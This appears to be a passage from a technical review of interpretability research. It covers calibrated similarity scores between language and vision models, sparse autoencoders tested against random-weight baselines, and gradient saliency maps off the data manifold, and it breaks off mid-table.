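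Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs, while a 32-layer and a 24-layer network have 768. If the similarity scores arising by chance were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would average 0.026 above the mean for the first two networks and 0.032 for the second two. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference between these maximums would be smaller.

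### Correcting the scores

The problem with width was already known. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Thompson and colleagues with pointing out in 2019 that CKA approaches 1 for unrelated random matrices as the ratio of features to inputs grows. The usual correction, *debiased CKA*, leaves out the diagonal of each table, which holds every input's dot product with itself. These entries are large and positive in any network, so they make any two tables look alike. Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated networks.

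*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this correction removes the bias from having few inputs, but not the bias from recording only some of the neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that for some families of data, no estimator of CKA is unbiased.

These corrections are specific to CKA, and they do not account for choosing the best layer pair. The *permutation calibration* of Gröger and colleagues works for any similarity score and covers the choice of layers as well:

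1. Score every pair of layers with the images and captions correctly matched, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer. Score all the layer pairs again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step a few hundred times.
4. Add s to the list of shuffled scores and find the value τ at the 95th percentile.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

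Shuffling breaks the link between images and captions but leaves each network's width, depth and activations unchanged. If the networks were unrelated, the correct matching would be statistically no different from a shuffle, and its score would exceed τ at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, the shuffles have to preserve the groups.

Suppose two small networks have a similarity score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two large ones have a score of 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, so the apparent increase with size disappears.

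In simulations with unrelated random data, raw CKA rose with width while the calibrated score stayed at zero. When Gröger and colleagues planted a common signal, the calibrated score detected stronger signals more often. The calibrated score also closely matched debiased CKA.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment of Huh and colleagues with the same 1,024 captioned images. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

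| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Distance after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The same correction removed much of the rise in global similarity but confirmed the rise in shared neighbours. The second result is to be expected, since its baseline of 0.0098 does not depend on width.

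Comparing language models with video models gave similar results. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability, but the number of shared neighbours rose for the two largest video encoders.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. All 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, so the networks share some global structure, but the evidence that they share more of it as they grow is now weaker.

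Calibration also did not weaken the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, because they had relied on shared neighbours from the start. But their theoretical argument predicts that idealized networks will agree on the whole table of dot products, and shared neighbours are much weaker evidence for that.

Gröger and colleagues also inferred that the networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. They used a version of CKA that counts only very small distances, and its scores were near 1 before calibration and near zero after. A raw score near 1 suggests that each input counted as similar only to itself, which would leave hardly any distances to compare. The near-zero calibrated scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks disagree about distances.

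### How local the shared structure is

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of distances. It used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration, but compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. The number of shared links also rose with model size. The paper then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between the two networks. When a 1% difference cut a link's weight to 37%, only about 6% of the calibrated similarity remained, for both neighbours and trees. A stricter measure automatically lowers similarity somewhat, but the increase with model size also weakened.

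You and colleagues therefore argue that the networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. The global part of this claim is doubtful, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these local links make up about 88% of the shared ones. The remaining links agreed more often than chance, but no trend with network size has been established.

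Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether even the shared neighbours are local. The ten nearest of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which may have little more in common than a broad category. They compared DINOv2, a vision model, with an OpenLLaMA language model. When they enlarged the set of inputs to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the baseline does not explain the result. When they instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the inputs, the score stayed stable as the set grew.

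Shi, Han and colleagues reply that part of this drop comes from the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set. Their measurements also support a real difference between vision and language models. When the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score between the two kinds of model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while language models that differed only in their random seed kept nearly the same score. Networks can therefore agree on close neighbours, but vision and language models mostly do not.

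### Whether calibration removed too much

Shi, Han and colleagues also defend the possibility of global convergence. They object to the step that calibrates the highest score over all layer pairs. The derivation of the √(log M) term gives every layer pair the same mean chance score, but the CKA baseline varies with the effective dimension of each layer. The shuffled maximum therefore tends to come from the layers with the highest baseline, which may not be the layers where the networks match best.

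Suppose a small language model reaches a similarity score of 0.30 at layers where the baseline is 0.05, and its highest baseline at any layer is 0.10. A larger model reaches 0.40 at layers with the same baseline, but its highest baseline is 0.35. If we use the highest baseline as the threshold, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 for the small model to 0.08 for the larger one. If we use the baseline of the matching layers, it rises from 0.26 to 0.37.

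In four families of language models, the threshold did follow the highest baseline. The correlation between CKA and model size changed as follows:

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi, Han and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is thin for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which contributed only three model sizes each. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum was also predicted to preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but it reversed the trend to −0.88.

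Debiased CKA should help settle the matter because its baseline is zero at every layer. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that its chance scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so choosing the best of several hundred layer pairs should add little to the score. In their experiments, calibration changed debiased CKA's trend by at most 0.06. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues reported, although they pooled all the models, whereas Shi, Han and colleagues measured trends within each family.

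The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing networks. With this step, and with the average shuffled score subtracted as a correction for chance, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours. When Shi, Han and colleagues only scaled the activations to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The correction did not prevent this reversal, even for shared neighbours.

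## Sparse autoencoders that find features in random networks

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces a list of candidate features from a network's activations, without the researcher having to choose the concepts first, as they would for a probe. Researchers judge the candidates by whether people can make sense of them and how well they reproduce the activations. As with similarity scores, these judgements mean little without a null baseline. Several groups have measured such baselines, using networks with random weights or SAEs with random directions, and on some common tests the baselines score close to ordinary SAEs.

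### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that copies its input by way of a wide middle layer in which only a few entries are active. From an activation x with n numbers, the encoder computes a code z with m numbers, where m is much larger than n. The decoder then turns the code into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Researchers call each entry of z a *latent*. Every latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space, so the output is a sum of directions weighted by the latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as the average of

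‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 latents active at a time. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. For example, TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of inputs.

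SAEs are designed this way because of superposition. An activation in superposition is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the decoder's output has the same form. An SAE that found the right list would therefore undo the superposition.

### When sparse features are recoverable

Suppose first that the feature directions are known and form the columns of a matrix A, so that x = A·a, where the code a has at most k non-zero entries. The code is recoverable if no other code with at most k non-zero entries gives the same x, which is called the *spark condition*. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition holds when any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. Random directions satisfy it when 2k ≤ n.

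An SAE's task is harder because it has to find the directions too. Hillar and Sommer prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that the spark condition is still enough if the data are sufficiently varied. Any dictionary of m directions that reproduces all the data exactly, using at most k directions for each data point, must then be the original up to order and scale.

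The proof is short when every activation contains exactly one feature. One activation for each feature gives the columns of A. Another dictionary B that represents each activation with one direction must contain a multiple of each column. Two columns of A cannot be multiples of the same direction in B, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition rules out. The m columns of A therefore match the m columns of B one to one.

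For larger k, "sufficiently varied" is a demanding condition. One version of the theorem uses k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active features, which is about 10⁵³ samples for 20 active features out of 3,200. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve.

An SAE's encoder limits it further. Hillar and Sommer's result holds for any method of computing the code, but an SAE uses a single linear map followed by a simple non-linearity. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the best code for each input, needs a width that grows only linearly in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

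There are also positive results. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE training algorithm recovers all the features under the paper's own statistical model of the data. Klindt and colleagues argue more generally that networks trained for classification represent the variables behind the data linearly, so sparse coding can recover these variables if they are sparse. Their argument assumes that the network needs all the variables for its task.

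### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations may not describe the model. They distinguished features of the activations, which explain the statistical structure of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. They claimed that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

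In one of their examples, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose that blue, red, square and circle have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of two of these directions and has length √2. An SAE could use either of two dictionaries with four latents:

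| Latents | Active for a blue square | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | Two, each of strength 1 | 2λ |
| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | One, of strength √2 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the one with combined features has the lower loss, so training favours it. The uniqueness theorem does not apply, because it requires data for every pair of features, and blue never occurs with red.

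Another of their examples is an MLP layer with ten neurons that together approximate x². Let x lie between 0 and 10, and let the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9). With outgoing weights of 1, 2, 2, …, 2, their weighted sum equals x² at every whole number and is at most 0.25 too high in between. At x = 3, the first three neurons have activations of 3, 2 and 1, and the weighted sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

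The rest of the network receives only this sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. The other nine dimensions are the null space of the output matrix. The activations alone don't determine which direction matters. If the outgoing weights were 1, 6, 12, …, 54 instead, the layer would compute x³ at every whole number with exactly the same activations. An SAE trained on those activations would find the same latents in both networks, although one uses x² and the other x³.

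With a single output, a researcher could look at the outgoing weights, so the Apollo researchers also described a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each with ten neurons, and write the results to a 10,000-dimensional stream. Each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average, and the output matrix has a null space of at least 30,000 dimensions. Latents in the wrong directions could still look meaningful, because they would tend to be active on inputs related to some function.

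### Objections to the argument

In the online discussion, one critic replied that the right concepts in the wrong arrangement are still useful. Latents for red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so their combined effect on later layers is the effect of red. The Apollo researchers answered that this defence works equally well for individual neurons, because neurons represent the activations without error and one could also combine them into the model's features by studying the later layers. They argued that finding those combinations is the purpose of a decomposition. The critic maintained that "red square" at least names concepts that a person understands, which a list of neuron values does not.

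Which of them is right depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether the network represents redness can use a latent for red squares, but someone tracing how the network reaches its answer needs to know that later layers read colour separately.

Another objection was that one can settle the matter by intervening on a latent and checking whether the output changes as expected. The Apollo researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but doubted that it could distinguish a feature of the model from a direction close to one.

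They also conceded that SAEs do not always find combined features. Suppose features come in two groups, and three from each group are active on a typical input. With one latent per pair of features, 3 × 3 = 9 latents would be active at once. With one per feature, only 3 + 3 = 6 would be, so the SAE would learn the separate features. But the model's later layers might still use the combinations, and the sparsity of the activations cannot show whether they do.

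The two networks with identical activations prove that no method restricted to activations can always find the model's features. The paper does not present its examples as proof that the approach must fail. How often this limitation matters in a trained language model is an empirical question.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

If the latents mostly reflect structure in the text, an SAE should also find sensible latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

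| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained values | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained values |
| Re-randomised, token vectors kept | Trained | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained values |
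| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, one language model wrote an explanation based on the text that most activated the latent. A language model then received passages with highlighted tokens and used the explanation to judge which highlights were correct.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The reconstruction scores of the trained and randomised models were also closer to each other than to the control's. But in the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

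Random weight matrices preserve the sparse structure of the text, which helps explain the result. At the start of the network, the vector at each position is the vector of a single token, so it is a sparse code with one active entry. If x = D·z for a sparse code z and a dictionary D, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives (W·D)·z, which has the same sparse code but new dictionary directions. The control lacks this structure because a token such as "cat" has a different vector every time it occurs.

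This reasoning covers only the linear parts of the network. Heap and colleagues also passed data through a small random network with ReLUs and found that even unstructured Gaussian data became easier to reconstruct sparsely. Random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the experiments do not show which effect matters more in transformers.

In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of SAEs blamed the scoring. They pointed out that latents for single tokens are the easiest kind to explain, and that the latents sampled from random networks were of this kind. They quoted a 2023 test in which Anthropic researchers found many single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "file", in a one-layer model with random weights, but could make little sense of the others. One contributor also described a latent in a trained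 model that responds to position in the text, and expected that no random network would produce one.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads across different tokens, with zero meaning that the latent responds to only one token. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise. The measure therefore separates trained networks from random ones, although high entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful. The control's entropy was also consistently high, because its latents responded to noise.

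### How many true features SAEs recover

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each sample. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, the same numbers as in the data. They measured how well an SAE recovered each true feature by the highest cosine similarity between that feature and any of the SAE's directions.

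In one version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the data contained enough information and that the other three SAEs failed because of their design or training.

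In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as the researchers expect in real networks. All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

Uneven feature frequencies partly explain the low recovery here. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing most features. This explanation does not apply when all features are equally common, so the result for equal frequencies is more damaging.

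The artificial data are also unusually crowded, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that no linear reading can bring the mean squared interference between pairs of features below the square of the Welch bound on overlapping directions, which is 0.0097 here. With 19 other features active, the interference in a reading is about √(19 × 0.0097), or 0.43, compared with a signal of about 1. Several hundred inactive features would read above 0.5, so a linear encoder would often pick the wrong latents even with the correct dictionary.

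Compressed sensing gives a similar comparison. Its methods need the number of dimensions n to be at least a constant times k·log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For the artificial data, which have 100 dimensions, k·log(m/k) is about 101. For the Gemma activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, it is about 980 if we take the settings of the SAEs with 160 active latents as the true numbers of features. The artificial data are therefore harder in the sense that they have fewer dimensions relative to k·log(m/k), although Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder because real features are correlated.

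They also ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. The four SAEs ranked in the same order on recovery as on explained variance. So reconstruction may still help rank SAEs, though a high value does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

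### Random directions on real activations

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines in which some part stays random. The *frozen decoder* has fixed random directions, and training changes only the encoder and biases. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The *frozen encoder* fixes the random weights that determine how strongly each input drives each latent, while training changes the thresholds and decoder.

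The headline scores are 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs in interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 in probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 in editing. The interpretability test resembles the one used by Heap and colleagues. The probing test predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant latent. The editing test, RAVEL, changes latents to alter one fact about a subject without altering others, for example changing the country of Paris to Japan while keeping its language as French.

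The headline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines, as the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE in every column. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

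The frozen decoder's high probing score has a geometric explanation. The test picks the most relevant latent, so a large dictionary helps even if it is random, as Korznikov and colleagues also point out. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.1 with any given concept direction, nearly five times the typical 0.02. The frozen decoder in the table is also not completely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the covariance of real activations.

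The soft-frozen decoder matters most for the claim about editing, and it is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁴, and conclude that the baseline is very unlikely to align with meaningful features. But partial alignment is always possible. If a starting direction s is orthogonal to a feature f, the direction 0.8s + 0.6f is allowed, and its similarity with f is 0.6, almost 30 times the typical similarity between random directions.

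Tighter limits reduce this freedom but do not remove it. A minimum similarity of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the feature. The editing score was 0.68 with that limit, 0.73 with the limit of 0.8, and 0.56 with fixed directions drawn uniformly at random. The small permitted movements seem to matter a great deal for editing. The experiment shows that good scores do not require directions close to the true features, though they may still require some learning.

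The editing test's score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would therefore score 0.5, with 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0, and still scored 0.485. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so their close agreement with the baselines there is little evidence of the quality of either.

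Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test separately.

### Measures that separate trained from random

Another way to test an SAE is to train it twice from different random starting points and compare the directions it finds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of the two sets of directions with that of random sets. With a small computing budget, the similarity stayed within 1.5% of the random baseline even though the reconstruction error appeared to have settled. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' observation that, after 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, against a final 86%, while most of its directions had hardly moved.

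Borobia and colleagues found a difference in the geometry of the dictionary itself. They use a quantity called *leverage*, which is 1 for a direction that the rest of the dictionary cannot reproduce at all, and close to 0 for one that it can reproduce easily. For a dictionary Φ with directions φᵢ as its columns, the leverage is

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ

The best linear reading of feature i has a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1 from the other features, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage. The leverages add up to the number of dimensions d, so the interference summed over all features is lowest when the leverages are equal. The dictionary then reaches the lower bound on interference for linear encoders.

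Random directions reach this bound almost exactly because their leverages are nearly equal. Closeness to the bound therefore does not by itself show that training finds efficient arrangements, although researchers had taken it as a sign of this. In seven random dictionaries, the interference was 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the minimum. In 40 matrices from published models (24 SAE decoders and 16 MLP output matrices), it was 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum.

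Fitting an SAE might make the leverages uneven regardless of the input. Borobia and colleagues could check this because EleutherAI, a research group, had published two sets of SAEs with the same training recipe, one for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one for a copy with random weights. Across the ten layers, the ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and at least 1.0105 for the trained model. The excess therefore comes from what the model learned, at least in this one pair.

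A higher ratio does not mean a better SAE. A dictionary made of several copies of the same orthogonal directions has a ratio of 1, even though its duplicate features are indistinguishable. Latents that are never active also affect the ratio. The ratio can help show that a dictionary reflects training, but not that its latents are the features the model uses.

Some of the standard tests are too noisy to settle such comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the most widely used collection of these tests. Two of the tests ablate latents and measure the effect on a probe. With 500 latents ablated, both gave lower scores as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

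Chanin also scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On the usual probing test with one latent, two individual scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is smaller than that. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004. It was the most reliable test in the study, but it still did not separate variants of the same SAE design well.

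## Gradient explanations in directions where the data do not vary

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine a network's activations, while a *saliency map* shows which parts of the input mattered to the output. For an image, it usually colours each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel's value, so a pixel counts as important if changing it slightly would change the output a lot. These derivatives together form the *gradient*.

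*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes a well-known weakness of saliency maps, which is that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero because the output has levelled off. Geometry predicts that saliency maps can also make the opposite error. Training does not determine the gradient in directions where the data do not vary, so the gradient can be large for pixels that play no part in classifying real images.

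### A shift that the softmax ignores

An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i)

Many saliency maps use the gradient of the predicted class's logit. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that this gradient is partly arbitrary, because adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient without changing any probability. The probabilities stay the same because the numerator and denominator of the softmax are both multiplied by exp(g(x)). The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every g.

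Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs sees only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and let g be 5x₂:

| | Original network | With 5x₂ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 5x₂ |
| Dog logit | 0 | 5x₂ |
| Probability of cat | 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)) | 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)) |
| Gradient of the cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |

The second network's saliency map highlights x₂ most, although x₂ has no effect on the probabilities.

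The gradient of the probability does not have this problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it as

∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ p_i ∇z_i)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. In the example, both networks give p(1 − p) times (2, 0), where p is the probability of cat. But the factor p(1 − p) is only about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident, so Lerma and Lucas suggest keeping logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is the probability's gradient divided by p(1 − p), so g still cancels and the small factor disappears. In the example, this gradient is (2, 0) at any level of confidence.

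The arbitrary part of the logits, which all classes share, should be small when there are many classes. The last layer usually computes each logit as the dot product of an activation and a weight vector for that class. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of these weight vectors, and their average keeps its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, the average of these independent random vectors is only about 3% as long as each one, compared with 32% for ten classes.

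Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, report results that fit this estimate. Using nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers, which distinguish 1,000 classes, they altered images in small steps along different gradients. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit but not the probability or the accuracy, whereas following a gradient with the direction of ∇p_c raised the probability and the accuracy. Subtracting the average gradient of the other classes, which cancels any g, gave results like those of the plain logit gradient, so the shift argument does not explain most of the failure. The logit gradient failed in these networks mostly because a single logit does not account for competing classes. For example, a change that makes an image look more like one species of gull may make it look even more like another.

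The choice of output still matters a great deal when two classes compete. Eriksson and colleagues took bird photos for which the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. Counting only the top two species, the second had an average probability of 29%. They then blurred everything except the regions that the method Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second species. Its probability rose to 46% with logit gradients and 76% with probability gradients. But logits do not always do worse. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found them useful for locating the relevant pixels, and the two kinds of map differed less when there were more classes.

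Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients look sensible if training does not determine them. They suggested that the logits implicitly model which images are likely for each class. To test this, they trained versions of a classifier whose logits modelled the images better or worse, then deleted the pixels that each version's gradient map ranked as least important. Accuracy fell least for the version with the better image model and for one trained to have small gradients. The gradients of these two versions also identified which pixels were unimportant to the ordinary classifier better than its own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on this test because it reflects the images, even if it comes from a different network.

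### A surface of lower dimension

Using probabilities removes the arbitrary g, but training constrains the probabilities only for inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose x₂ is 0 in every image and a network correctly computes x₁. Then x₁ + c·x₂ fits the data equally well for any number c, and its gradient is (1, c).

Natural images seem to lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The directions along the surface at any point form its *tangent space* there. If the surface has k dimensions and the input space has d, fitting a function on the surface determines its gradient in k directions and leaves it undetermined in the other d − k. Similarly, the data may not determine how a model behaves when an intervention pushes its activations outside their normal range.

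For DNA, the surface is known exactly. Networks usually receive each position in a sequence as four numbers, 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the other three, so the numbers always add up to 1. A network could therefore add c times (their sum − 1) to its output without changing its prediction for any real sequence, but this would add c to all four derivatives.

Training need not remove the free part. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks whose data lie in a flat subspace, and train only the first layer. Each training step changes a neuron's incoming weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weights at right angles to the data keeps its random starting value. If the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused, and k of the m neurons are active on an input,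 the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with high probability. For the small photos in the CIFAR-10 dataset, 216 of 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance. If the other 2,856 were entirely unused and half the neurons were active, the bound would be 0.48. The whole gradient has a typical length of 0.71 before training, so the leftover part is substantial. Real photos do vary a little in the other directions, which gives training some influence there.

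### Measurements on trained networks

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a gradient lies along the surface by dividing the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space by the length of the gradient. A random vector scores about √(k/d), which is the null baseline.

The researchers wanted a surface they knew exactly, so they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate new digits, each from ten numbers. The images had 1,024 pixels, which put the score expected by chance at 0.1. The gradients of a classifier with over 99% accuracy scored 0.31 on average, well above chance, but a gradient with that score still has 90% of its squared length off the surface. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had to estimate the surface, using 144 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 gradients in their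 user study averaged 0.27, barely above the chance score of 0.22.

The user study tested whether people prefer maps that lie along the surface. Participants judged which of two maps better highlighted the object (for CIFAR-10) or was more structured (for digits), without being told what the maps were:

| Maps compared | Average score | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: gradient / gradient times pixel values | 0.27 / 0.43 | 36 / 217 |
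| Digits: part off the surface / part along it | 0 / 1 | 0 / 580 |
| Digits: two maps of the same image | 0.32 / 0.38 | 143 / 315 |

The preference is clear, but it is weak evidence that the preferred maps describe the network better. Multiplying by the pixel values makes almost any map resemble the image. A direction along the surface is a small change from one digit to another, so even a random one looks structured, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore propose alignment with the surface as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation. Whether alignment is necessary depends on the explanation's purpose. If a network responds to changes off the surface, the gradient correctly reflects this, and someone studying how the network fails may want to know.

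A classifier can be highly accurate without its gradients aligning with the data surface. The digit classifier's gradients started at the random baseline, quickly became more aligned early in training, then became less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also construct a problem where a classifier makes no errors but its gradient is at right angles to the surface for almost half of the inputs.

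The DNA networks provide a cleaner measurement. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, calculated the angle between the gradient and the surface at each position. The last column shows what random directions in four dimensions would give:

| Angle to the surface | Positions in trained networks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
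| Over 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
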